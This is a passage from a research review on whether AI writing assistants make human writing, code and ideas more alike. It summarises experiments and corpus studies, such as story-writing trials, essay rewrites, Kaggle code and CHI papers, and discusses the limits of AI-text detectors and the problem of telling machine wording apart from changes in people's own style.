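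The stories had also moved toward the model's ideas. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the first AI idea its writer had received, or with a random AI idea on the same topic if the writer had received none. Stories in both AI groups were about 5% closer to that idea than stories by people working alone. Psychologists call this tendency to stay near a given starting point "anchoring". Access to GPT-4 was assigned at random, so the result is evidence that the stories depended on the AI ideas, not only that they resembled them.

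Writers with five ideas and writers with one differed by only 0.15 points in how varied their writing was, which is too little to conclude much from. The extra ideas may have added little variety because every idea on a given topic came from the same model and the same one-sentence prompt.

A separate group of 600 people rated the stories. Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness covered how publishable a story was and how well it suited its audience. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained most, while the highest scorers gained little. Because each reader sees only a few of the stories, a story can seem more novel to them and still make the whole collection less varied. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI but the group ends up with less variety.

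### Accepting the model's defaults

People also accept choices they never asked a model to make, such as genre, tone or which side of an argument to take. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 used it lightly, mostly for information or advice. The rest had it generate a large part of the essay, so most of their wording came from the model.

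On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from those written alone. Light users' essays were scattered among those of the control group. Heavy users were also less likely to take a side. The share of essays that a language model classified as neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who had worked alone.

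The difference between light and heavy users is weaker evidence than it looks, because access to the model was random but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let the model write their essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Two-dimensional maps of embeddings can also make groups look more separate than they are. Still, self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole cluster, since the heavy users' essays occupied an area of the map that contained no essays from the control group.

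A model's defaults may suit some writers better than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied Indian and American writers who received AI suggestions, so the text is again a mixture of human and AI wording. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the suggestions in this study moved the prose toward Western norms of style. This convergence most affects the writers whose style was furthest from those norms. If their style is already rare in a model's training data, the next model's data will contain even less of it.

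*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* tested different ways of dividing story-writing between people and AI. GPT-4o sorted the stories into nine genres, often assigning several to the same story. Stories written without AI averaged 3.45 genres, and those from the group that left the most creative work to AI averaged 4.07. But as AI did more of the creative work, the stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. A collection of such stories therefore contains less about the writers' own lives, which a model can learn about only from the writers, and more of the fantasy plots it can already supply.

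### Letting the model edit

Editing seems safer because the person has already decided what to say. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The student's own revision showed how the essay would have changed without AI, a comparison few studies can make.

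The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions. All three models made larger changes, and they moved the essays in much the same direction, into an area of the embedding space that contained no human essay. The models also replaced more words, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and grows as their word frequencies differ. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while general edits by Claude Haiku, the mildest of the three models, averaged 0.476.

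When the researchers requested only minimal changes, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. When Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, it removed "perhaps", wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and described America as unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. No students took part in this stage, so the test measures the edits that models offer, and real writers probably accept only some of them.

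Inoshita and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind, also without live writers. They took 1,375 student essays, some about limiting car use in cities and others about the US Electoral College, and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one under three prompts. The first prompt asked only for improvement, the second asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5-mini also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, which brought the total to 6,875 including the originals. GPT-5 scored each essay on several features of its structure. The table shows the change in the variance of these scores from the originals to the rewritten essays. A negative number means that the essays became more alike.

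| Feature | "Improve" | Detailed instructions | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Much of the first row reflects good editing. On a five-point scale, the third of the essays with the weakest links rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 after a request to improve them, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The next model loses little from this, just as it loses little from corrected spelling.

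The second row is more worrying for rare cases. GPT-5-mini raised the structural originality of the least original essays from 1.00 to 1.72, but lowered it for the 34 most original essays from 2.86 to 2.05. Scores would probably fall somewhat in any group chosen for high scores, because high scores are partly luck. The rest of the fall suggests that the model replaced unusual ways of organising an essay with more standard ones.

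The effect on depth of argument depended on the prompt, with a vague request making the essays more alike and detailed instructions making them differ more. The increases in the last two rows are less certain. The range of viewpoints widened clearly only for the Electoral College essays. Movement between abstract and concrete widened for the essays on cars but narrowed slightly for the others.

GPT-5 did all the scoring, which is another reason for caution. If it gives about 4 to any essay with competent links between paragraphs, the scores will bunch together even where readers would see differences. The rewritten essays also contain machine wording throughout, so they are evidence about the direct route. Their average scores on the five features were more than twice as far from those of the students' originals as from those of the essays GPT-5-mini wrote alone.

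### When AI ideas add variety

The main contrary result comes from Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. Their 844 volunteers, recruited mostly from Reddit and a newsletter for creative professionals, submitted 3,414 ideas for creative uses of a tire, a shoe, a bottle, a table or a pair of pants. This was a version of the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test. Before giving an idea, each participant ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT-3.5, and these were either labeled as AI ideas or left unlabeled. Participants then wrote their own ideas, so the experiment tested exposure to AI ideas while leaving the wording to humans.

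Each new idea became an example for the next participants in the same condition, forming a chain. The researchers started a new chain after every 20 people and ran seven chains for each combination of object and condition. This let them watch a group's ideas change over time, which is not possible in most experiments of this kind.

Participants who saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas than those who saw only human ones. The researchers measured variety by the cosine distance between pairs of ideas and compared conditions using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither condition tends to have larger values. Delta was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. A delta of 0.31 means that a distance from the AI condition is larger than one from the human-only condition about 65% of the time. With only a few AI examples, delta was 0.11 without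 labels, and variety did not increase significantly with labels. None of the conditions changed how creative the individual ideas were.

In the control chains, ideas became more alike from one participant to the next, as people picked up themes from the examples they saw. In the chains with many AI examples, diversity held steady or rose slightly. ChatGPT's ideas seem to have interrupted the convergence that occurred without them.

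The result is good evidence that contact with AI does not always make people's ideas more alike. It is less reassuring about whether those ideas are independent of AI, because the additional variety came from showing people ChatGPT's ideas, and the researchers found signs that people adopted some of them. For instance, when the examples had labels, people tended to stay closer to the AI ideas for objects they found difficult, although five objects are too few to establish a pattern. A collection of such ideas would score higher on any measure of diversity, but a developer who trained the next ChatGPT on it would be getting back some of the variety that the old one had supplied.

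Researchers other than Ashkinaze and colleagues have also found no homogenization. Contractor and Reyes, for example, found that essays were no more alike when their writers could use AI.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the AI supplied and in how much of the final wording was human, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What the AI supplied | Final wording | Differences between texts |
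|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He, GPT-3 | Suggested continuations | Mixed | No clear change |
| Padmakumar and He, InstructGPT | Suggested continuations | Mixed | Fell |
| Doshi and Hauser | Up to five story ideas | Human | Fell |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, high exposure | Many example ideas | Human | Rose |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, light users | Mostly information and advice | Mostly human | Little visible change |
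| Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users | A large part of the essay | Mostly machine | Fell |
| Inoshita and colleagues | A rewritten essay | Mostly machine | Fell or rose, depending on the feature |

Diversity fell in one experiment with fully human wording and rose in another, so human wording alone doesn't determine the outcome. A more important difference between the two experiments is in their control groups. Doshi and Hauser's control group saw no ideas, while the control group of Ashkinaze and colleagues saw six ideas from other participants and drifted toward them.

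A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that two people who don't use AI have the same idea with probability h, that two people who follow the model do so with probability m, and that one person of each kind share an idea with probability c. If a share s of all people follow the model, the probability that two people chosen at random have the same idea is

(1 − s)²h + 2s(1 − s)c + s²m.

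Suppose that people without AI work alone, and take the invented figures h = 2%, m = 10% and c = 1%. The chance of a match rises from 2% to 3.5% if half of them follow the model, and to 10% if all of them do. Now suppose that people without AI copy one another, so that h is also 10%. If half of them follow the model instead, the chance of a match falls from 10% to 5.5%, because a second source adds variety even when it is as narrow as the first. If everyone switches to the model, the chance returns to 10%.

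This also helps explain why the number of AI ideas has no consistent effect. More AI examples increased diversity in the chains, where they offered an alternative to what other participants had written. Doshi and Hauser's writers did not see other participants' work, and giving them up to five AI ideas instead of one made little difference.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effects from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found that homogenization also depends on the task. It was stronger when the task narrowed the range of possible ideas than in open-ended tests of divergent thinking, which ask people for ideas that are as unusual as possible. The Alternate Uses Task is one of these open-ended tests, which makes the result of Ashkinaze and colleagues less surprising.

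The conference version of the meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect across all the studies of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores with and without AI followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the group without AI about 59% of the time. The effect held up when the researchers varied their analysis, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, did not explain it.

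The meta-analysis is good evidence that homogenization occurs in the kinds of tasks researchers have studied, but its average effect is a poor guide to any particular dataset because it combines different tasks and ways of using AI. A writing assistant's effect on the web also depends on how many people use it. A small effect on each pair of authors can still matter in a large dataset, since even a slight correlation between authors sharply reduces the effective number of independent authors. The meta-analysis doesn't report such a correlation, and it can't be derived directly from d.

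The choice of model clearly mattered in Padmakumar and He's study, where essays converged when people wrote with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained on human feedback, but such training does not always lead to homogenization. ChatGPT-3.5 was also trained this way, and its ideas increased diversity in the chains. A model with less varied ideas than a base model can still add more variety than six people who have been reading one another's ideas.

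A study's choice of measure can determine whether it finds an effect. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the share of distinct words differed only slightly, at 11.9% in essays written alone and 11.5% in those written with InstructGPT. The difference was clearer in longer phrases, where the share of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 0.9% to 2.3%. Inoshita and colleagues found homogenization in the links between paragraphs but greater diversity in the range of viewpoints, and would have missed one of these effects if they had used only one measure. Few of these experiments count rare ideas directly.

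### Short sessions with older models

Nearly all of these experiments record what people produced in one sitting. Padmakumar and He found that writers' own text stayed as varied as before, but they warn that this could change with repeated use. People might come to rely on the model more, or learn to recognise its usual suggestions and avoid them. A single session can't show which would happen, and even the chains in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment followed groups of ideas rather than individual people over months.

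The experiments also restrict what people can do with the model. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could only press a button that sent a fixed prompt, whereas people at home can describe their own characters or ask for something stranger. Their own details would probably make the model's ideas more particular to them. The study may therefore overstate homogenization for people who write careful prompts, though it may be about right for people who paste in a vague request. Later experiments have tried paying people for originality or giving them several different assistants.

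OpenAI has since replaced the models that the live participants used, from InstructGPT to GPT-4o-mini. Newer models write better, which could make people more willing to accept their suggestions. The similar ideas in *IDEAFix* and the uniform edits by GPT-5-mini suggest that newer models don't necessarily offer more variety. No experiment has yet measured how much these changes affect people who have used successive models for several years. Many of those people have published their writing throughout that time, but no one randomly assigned them to use AI.

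## Changes in published text since ChatGPT

Published writing covers years that experiments do not. Researchers can measure changes fairly well by comparing the same kind of text from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They struggle to explain these changes because ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, which left no control group, and because they rarely know which authors used it.

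### Stories, local news and paper abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. Three datasets begin in 2018 and continue past ChatGPT's release: 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint site arXiv. The other four pair texts with information about their writers, such as age or personality.

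The researchers calculated five measures of complexity for each text. Four measure vocabulary, for example by the share of distinct words, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They took the variance of each measure across all texts from the same month, then averaged the five variances. If this average falls, the texts have become more alike in complexity, but not necessarily in content. Several of the vocabulary measures depend on text length, so the average could also fall because the texts became more similar in length.

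They then fitted this model to the monthly figures:

variance = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + b₃ × time since the launch

Here b₁ is the trend before ChatGPT's launch, b₂ is any jump at the launch, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The trend after the launch is therefore b₁ + b₃.

| Texts | Trend before launch | Sudden change at launch | Trend after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
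| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 | None detectable | −0.0022 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | None detectable | −0.0023 |
| Patch articles | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0019 |

All three series turned downward or fell faster after ChatGPT's launch. The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike before the launch, and afterward they converged almost three times as fast. Only Patch shows an immediate drop, which is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because a large share of Patch's contributors would have had to adopt it within weeks. A change in how Patch edits or selects articles could also have caused the drop. The Patch data end in November 2023, a year after the launch, and the change in their trend is barely significant (p = 0.049).

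The researchers also estimated how much of each month's text was machine-written, using Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They then used a Granger causality test to check whether the AI share in past months helped predict the variance better than past variance alone. It did for arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002) but not for Patch (p = 0.114). The test only establishes timing, so anything that raised AI use first and uniformity later would also pass it. The Reddit result is also fragile because it uses 20 months of history for both series, which means fitting about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data.

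Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), presents the study as showing that language models are making writing styles more similar. The three series alone support the weaker claim that these texts became more uniform after ChatGPT's launch than expected from earlier trends.

### What rewriting removes

The evidence about cause comes from a test in which Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, using a range of prompts. The table shows how the variance of complexity changed under two of these prompts, calculated from the rounded variances in the paper. One prompt asked the model only to rephrase the text, and the other asked for the best syntax and grammar, plus any other necessary revisions.

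| Model | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% (not significant) | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Most of these results fit the study's headline figure, a fall of 21% to 50%. The clear exception is Llama 3, which made the abstracts more varied when it corrected their grammar. The test covers only two of the seven datasets.

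These percentages describe early writing assistants. GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT at its launch, and the developers of all three models had released several newer generations by the time the final paper appeared. Newer models may flatten style more or less, although GPT-5-mini still made student essays more alike in structure when Inoshita and colleagues tested it.

Sourati and colleagues report that the rewriting preserved meaning, since 87% of rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3. Scores this coarse can miss small changes that matter, such as Claude Haiku's deletion of "perhaps" from a student's essay.

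The researchers tested whether rewriting also hides who wrote a text, using the four datasets with information about authors. These contain speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, essays by 2,348 psychology students, Facebook posts by 2,691 people and short reactions to news articles by 57 people. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the authors' traits from the original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines how many cases of each kind a classifier finds with how often it is right, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

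The average loss was about six points, a large part of the classifiers' small original advantage over random guessing. The last column of the table gives the loss as a share of that advantage.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
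| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

Rewriting also biased the classifiers' errors. They more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats, and they tended to predict that authors were older, more often male, more moral and less empathetic than they were. This is worse for training a model than random noise, because more data does not remove a shared bias.

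The researchers then looked at single cues, such as the link between extraversion and the use of pronouns. They describe many of these links as washed away, but some barely changed. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it no longer statistically significant. The stronger links survived, including the one between neuroticism and negative-emotion words (0.190 before, 0.199 after). But the gap between men and women in their use of negative-emotion words shrank by almost two thirds.

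Most writing shows only faint signs of the writer's traits, but personal style is often strong enough to identify an individual. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of that style survives when an AI assistant rewrites a text for clarity and professionalism. They used texts written before generative AI and a neural model called LUAR, which compares a text with a profile of each candidate author's style.

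| Texts | Candidate authors | LUAR correct, originals | LUAR correct, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15% |
| Work email | 20 | 71.3% | 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 71% | 70% |

The main assistant was a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash caused similar losses of 52 to 61 points on the blogs and email. Most of the signal was still lost when the assistant was asked to preserve the author's voice. A conventional grammar corrector lowered LUAR's score on the blogs by only 15 points, so most of the loss came from rephrasing rather than fixing mistakes.

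LUAR could still attribute the rewritten news articles because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which it could recognise. When Malik and Awan used only function words (words such as "of" and "the", which reveal little about the topic), attribution accuracy fell for the news articles as well. The rewriting had therefore removed the journalists' style too.

Collecting more AI-rewritten text from the same person doesn't recover their style. In a test with 20 bloggers, the authorship model LUAR identified every author once it had eight original posts from each. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. This is what you would expect if the assistant makes the same substitutions in every post.

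Both studies trained their classifiers only on original texts, so part of the loss may come from the classifiers' unfamiliarity with rewritten prose. A model trained on the rewritten texts might learn to use traces that these classifiers missed. But Malik and Awan found that the rewritten texts were more alike in style, so there was probably less to learn from them.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

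Studies of publications show much smaller changes than tests in which AI rewrites a text, and some of the changes in publications started too early for ChatGPT to have caused them.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested whether a classifier can still recognise an author's native language, or L1, from an English abstract. They used 1,200 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Each of eight language groups, including American and British English, had 50 abstracts from each of three periods. To label a paper, they had a language model guess the authors' likely countries of origin from their names, and kept the paper only if the guesses matched the authors' institutions and the key authors agreed.

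| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% correct | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.8% correct | 62.8% | 59.0% |

Random guessing would get 12.5%. The significant drop in accuracy came between the first two periods, around the time when neural machine translation, such as the system Google released in 2016, became good enough for researchers to use. The drop after ChatGPT was not significant for either classifier. But with 400 abstracts per period, the margin of error on the difference is six to seven points, so a real further drop of five points could easily have gone undetected. For some combinations of language and period, the study had fewer than 50 papers and repeated some of them, which makes the true margin a little wider.

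The averages combine very different results for different languages. For Japanese authors, the Qwen3 classifier's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and then to 0.46, while for Chinese authors it ended where it began, at about 0.87. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use Chinese models, which may alter English differently, but they have no data on which tools anyone used.

When Utami and Sasano had language models rewrite the oldest abstracts, F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.35, compared with about 0.11 from before 2016 to 2025. The Qwen3 classifier recognised 56% of the British papers before GPT-4o rewrote their abstracts and 11% afterwards. Real authors don't run every abstract through the same model, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. If machine translation did cause the earlier decline, even an archive that stops before ChatGPT contains machine influence.

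The study of CHI papers by Kosch and colleagues has the longest baseline. It compares 2021–2023 with 2024–2026 because the 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT to write their submissions. Average word length rose by 5%, from 5.36 to 5.63 characters, and a standard reading-ease score fell from 29.4 to 22.3. Both changes were larger than in any of the 37 earlier pairs of three-year periods. But the estimated turning points are 2021 for the share of long words and 2022 for average word length, and authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

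Kosch and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that language models shrink linguistic diversity, because vocabulary within the papers became more varied. Their main measure, which tracks how far a text runs before its words start repeating, rose by 19%. Sourati and colleagues found a fall in a different quantity, the variance in complexity between texts. A typical paper can use a richer vocabulary while papers differ less in how rich their vocabulary is. Sourati and colleagues also found that average complexity rose, so the two teams may have observed the same change.

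The CHI measure that comes closest to capturing homogenization is the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two of 25 randomly chosen papers. It stayed at 0.37–0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise is small, began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, and ended when AI use was probably at its highest. Such measures are also easy to get wrong. An earlier version counted the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers from 2020.

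### Wording and approach in code

What people say is hard to separate from how they say it in prose. Burtch chose computer code because programmers can vary their method and their variable names independently. He analysed 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants build models to make predictions from data.

His simplest example is the random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers usually regard the value as unimportant, and many pick 42 because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42, and the share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month. The share then grew by about 1.2 points a month and reached 91.9% in May 2026.

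Burtch then compared whole programs within each competition. He measured wording by counting short sequences of code, giving more weight to uncommon ones. He measured approach with an embedding model built to find code that does the same job. He checked the method on artificial programs that combined five approaches with five naming styles, and the embedding model grouped them by approach.

The average distance in wording fell by 0.0017 a month relative to its earlier trend, which adds up to roughly 9% by mid-2026. The distance in approach did not fall significantly. Most of the convergence was in routine coding such as naming variables, loading data and drawing plots. Contestants' choice of learning algorithm showed no such change, and the programs with the most unusual wording stayed as unusual as before. Burtch attributes this to people telling the assistant which method they want and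 leaving it to fill in the rest.

The evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. The 95% confidence interval for approach runs from a monthly fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so a moderate convergence could have gone undetected. Burtch also trained a classifier to recognise AI-written comments in code. In competitions where the AI share was ten percentage points higher, programs were 0.017 closer in wording and 0.009 closer in approach, both statistically significant differences. Kaggle also rewards contestants for doing better than everyone else, so they have an incentive to look for unusual methods, and office programmers may not share that incentive.

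For training a coding model, a loss of approaches would matter far more. A model trained on only one way to handle missing data will struggle to suggest another, but one trained on code that always uses 42 has lost almost nothing useful. Wording matters more in prose because language models have to learn it. To train a model that understands and writes for many kinds of people, a developer needs examples such as a Japanese researcher's English or the phrasing typical of a certain age group. Convergence in wording may do little harm to a model's reasoning but a good deal of harm to what it learns about how people write.

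### One corpus, several explanations

If recent articles sound more like a chatbot than older ones did, chatbots may have written or edited some of them, or people may have written them all after absorbing the style. Researchers call this an identification problem because you can't tell from the articles alone which explanation is right. The distinction matters here because chatbot authorship belongs to the direct route and people absorbing the style belongs to the indirect route.

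A little algebra shows where the difficulty lies. Let m be how often machine text uses a certain word, h how often people now use it, and a the share of machine text in the collection. The word's overall frequency is

p = a × m + (1 − a) × h.

Researchers can count how often a word appears in a collection and measure how often a model uses it by generating text. They don't know what share of the collection is machine text or how often people now use the word themselves. In CHI papers, Kosch and colleagues found "delve" 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022 and 0.64 times in 2024. If chatbots used it 6 times per 10,000 words, the increase would fit a collection that is 9.6% machine text, with people using "delve" as often as before. It would equally fit a collection with no machine text in which people used the word nine times as often as before, or one with 5% machine text in which they used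 it five times as often.

Variance has the same problem. If human texts have variance V_h, machine texts have variance V_m, and their averages differ by d, the variance of the mixture is

(1 − a) × V_h + a × V_m + a(1 − a) × d².

Suppose human text has a variance (V_h) of 1, machine text has a variance (V_m) of 0.5, and machine text makes up 20% of the collection (a). If the two kinds of text have the same average, the overall variance falls to 0.9, the same as if there were no machine text and the variance of human writing had fallen by 10%. If their averages differ by 1, the overall variance rises to 1.06 because the machine texts form a separate group. Very uniform machine text can therefore make a collection look more diverse when it first arrives. The decline that Sourati and colleagues found could come from machine text or from people writing more alike, and finding no decline would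 not have ruled out either.

A word's later frequency can help show whether its earlier rise came from AI-generated wording or from people adopting the word. "Delve" had fallen back to 0.06 per 10,000 words by 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing "delve" and similar giveaway words. If so, most of the earlier rise in "delve" was probably AI-generated wording, since people who had adopted the word would be unlikely to drop it so quickly. But the same drop would occur if authors had learned to delete "delve" to avoid suspicion.

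### What could separate the explanations

On benchmarks, the detector Binoculars catches more than 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human ones. But if 5% of a collection is machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of those texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will still be wrong about roughly one in six of the texts it flags. Detectors can also do worse outside benchmarks. Kosch and colleagues cite research in which detectors wrongly flagged writing that departs from standard English, and they note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of low accuracy.

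The errors can also distort estimates of how much people's own writing has changed. Someone who has absorbed a chatbot's style writes more predictable text, so a detector based on predictability is more likely to flag it as machine-written. A researcher who removes every flagged text then removes evidence that people's writing has changed. Lightly edited texts may go undetected and make people's writing seem to have changed when it hasn't. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically tested Binoculars on mixed texts. Malik and Awan warn that heavily rewritten messages may be hard to trace either to their author or to an AI, but they base the claim about detectors on earlier research and did not test it.

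Estimating the AI share of a whole collection is more reliable than judging single texts. Liang and colleagues, for example, estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024. But an estimate that uses pre-ChatGPT writing as its sample of human style will count any later change in people's own style as AI.

Another possible explanation is that different people are now writing, which researchers can test by following the same authors over time. The number of CHI papers rose from 637 in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, and newcomers may write differently for reasons unrelated to AI. Kosch and colleagues did not follow individual authors, but they point out that earlier changes in CHI's membership never produced shifts of this size. New authors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, though they could explain part of it. Burtch did follow individuals,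 and found that among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT's release, programs still moved closer to those of their rivals in wording (by 0.032, p = 0.04) but not in approach. He can therefore rule out newcomers as the whole cause, but he cannot tell whether a veteran pasted in AI code or picked up AI habits.

A shift in topics can also make texts more or less alike, so Kosch and colleagues tested whether a classifier could date papers from their function words alone. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, it identified the later one 86% of the time. It was right only 58% of the time when comparing papers from 2011–2013 with those from 2014–2016, so something in CHI's style had changed unusually fast. Use of "delve" also rose almost as much in papers that never mentioned language models as in those that did. Neither test rules out every other cause. For instance, CHI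 dropped its page limits in 2021, just as words began to get longer.

| Study | Changes of topic | Changes of author | Earlier trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues, monthly series | Not controlled | Not controlled | Straight line from 2018 |
| Utami and Sasano, three periods | Not controlled | Same eight language groups, different people | Two earlier periods |
| Kosch and colleagues | Function words | Not controlled | Up to four decades |
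| Burtch | Same competition | Same contestants | Straight line from 2019 |

None of these designs separates machine wording from a change in people's own writing. To do that, researchers need words they know a person produced without AI, which they can get from supervised exams and ordinary conversation. Kosch and colleagues cite a study in which words typical of ChatGPT also became more common in unscripted academic podcasts.

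## Unassisted writing, speech and play after contact with AI

Carryover is a change in a person's unassisted output caused by earlier use of AI or exposure to it. In a supervised exam, an unscripted conversation or a tournament game, AI can't supply the words or moves. If people still produce something closer to AI output than they otherwise would have, the people themselves must have changed.

Carryover is the strictest test of the indirect route, because wording supplied by a chatbot can't explain a positive result. A negative result is less informative. Someone who asks a chatbot to outline every essay still depends on it, even if she would write exactly as she did in 2021 without it. Developers mostly collect text from people who could have consulted a chatbot while writing, so that text could depend on AI even if carryover never occurred.

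### A second essay one week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college. In a supervised computer lab, each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. About a week later, all the students had 20 minutes to write a second essay answering a different question on the same topic. They had not known about this essay in advance and could not use AI or any other resource.

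About two thirds of the students with access to the account used it. In the chat logs, 56% of the AI group asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text. The researchers ran all the essays through the AI detector Pangram 4 and calculated each essay's average cosine similarity to the others in its group that answered the same question. The 95% intervals in the table were calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

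| Measure | Students without AI access | Effect of AI access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay: text flagged as AI | 6.6% | +22.2 points | +12.8 to +31.6 |
| First essay: similarity | 0.788 | +0.003 | −0.011 to +0.017 |
| Second essay: text flagged as AI | 0.3% | +0.7 points | −1.3 to +2.7 |
| Second essay: similarity | 0.753 | 0.000 | −0.031 to +0.031 |

In the first essays, students with access to AI had much more text flagged as machine-written than students without it, but their essays were no more similar to each other. In the second essays, the difference in flagged text had disappeared, and the estimated effect of AI access on similarity was zero.

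The interval for the second essays rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. Essays that answered the same question had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for essays on the same topic that answered different questions. An effect of 0.031 would be a little under half of that difference. The 204 scores aren't independent, because each essay also counts toward the scores of the others in its group, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the interval suggests. The estimate also includes students who had access to ChatGPT but never used it. For those who used ChatGPT because they were allowed to, the estimate is 0.001, with an interval from about −0.042 to +0.044.

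Some knowledge may have carried over even though style did not. A week later, the AI group scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test of the topic, and graders rated their second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, though either difference could be due to chance. If the gains are real, the students learned facts with ChatGPT's help and later put them in their own words. Their essays would then still depend on the chatbot for those facts, and a similarity score might not detect this.

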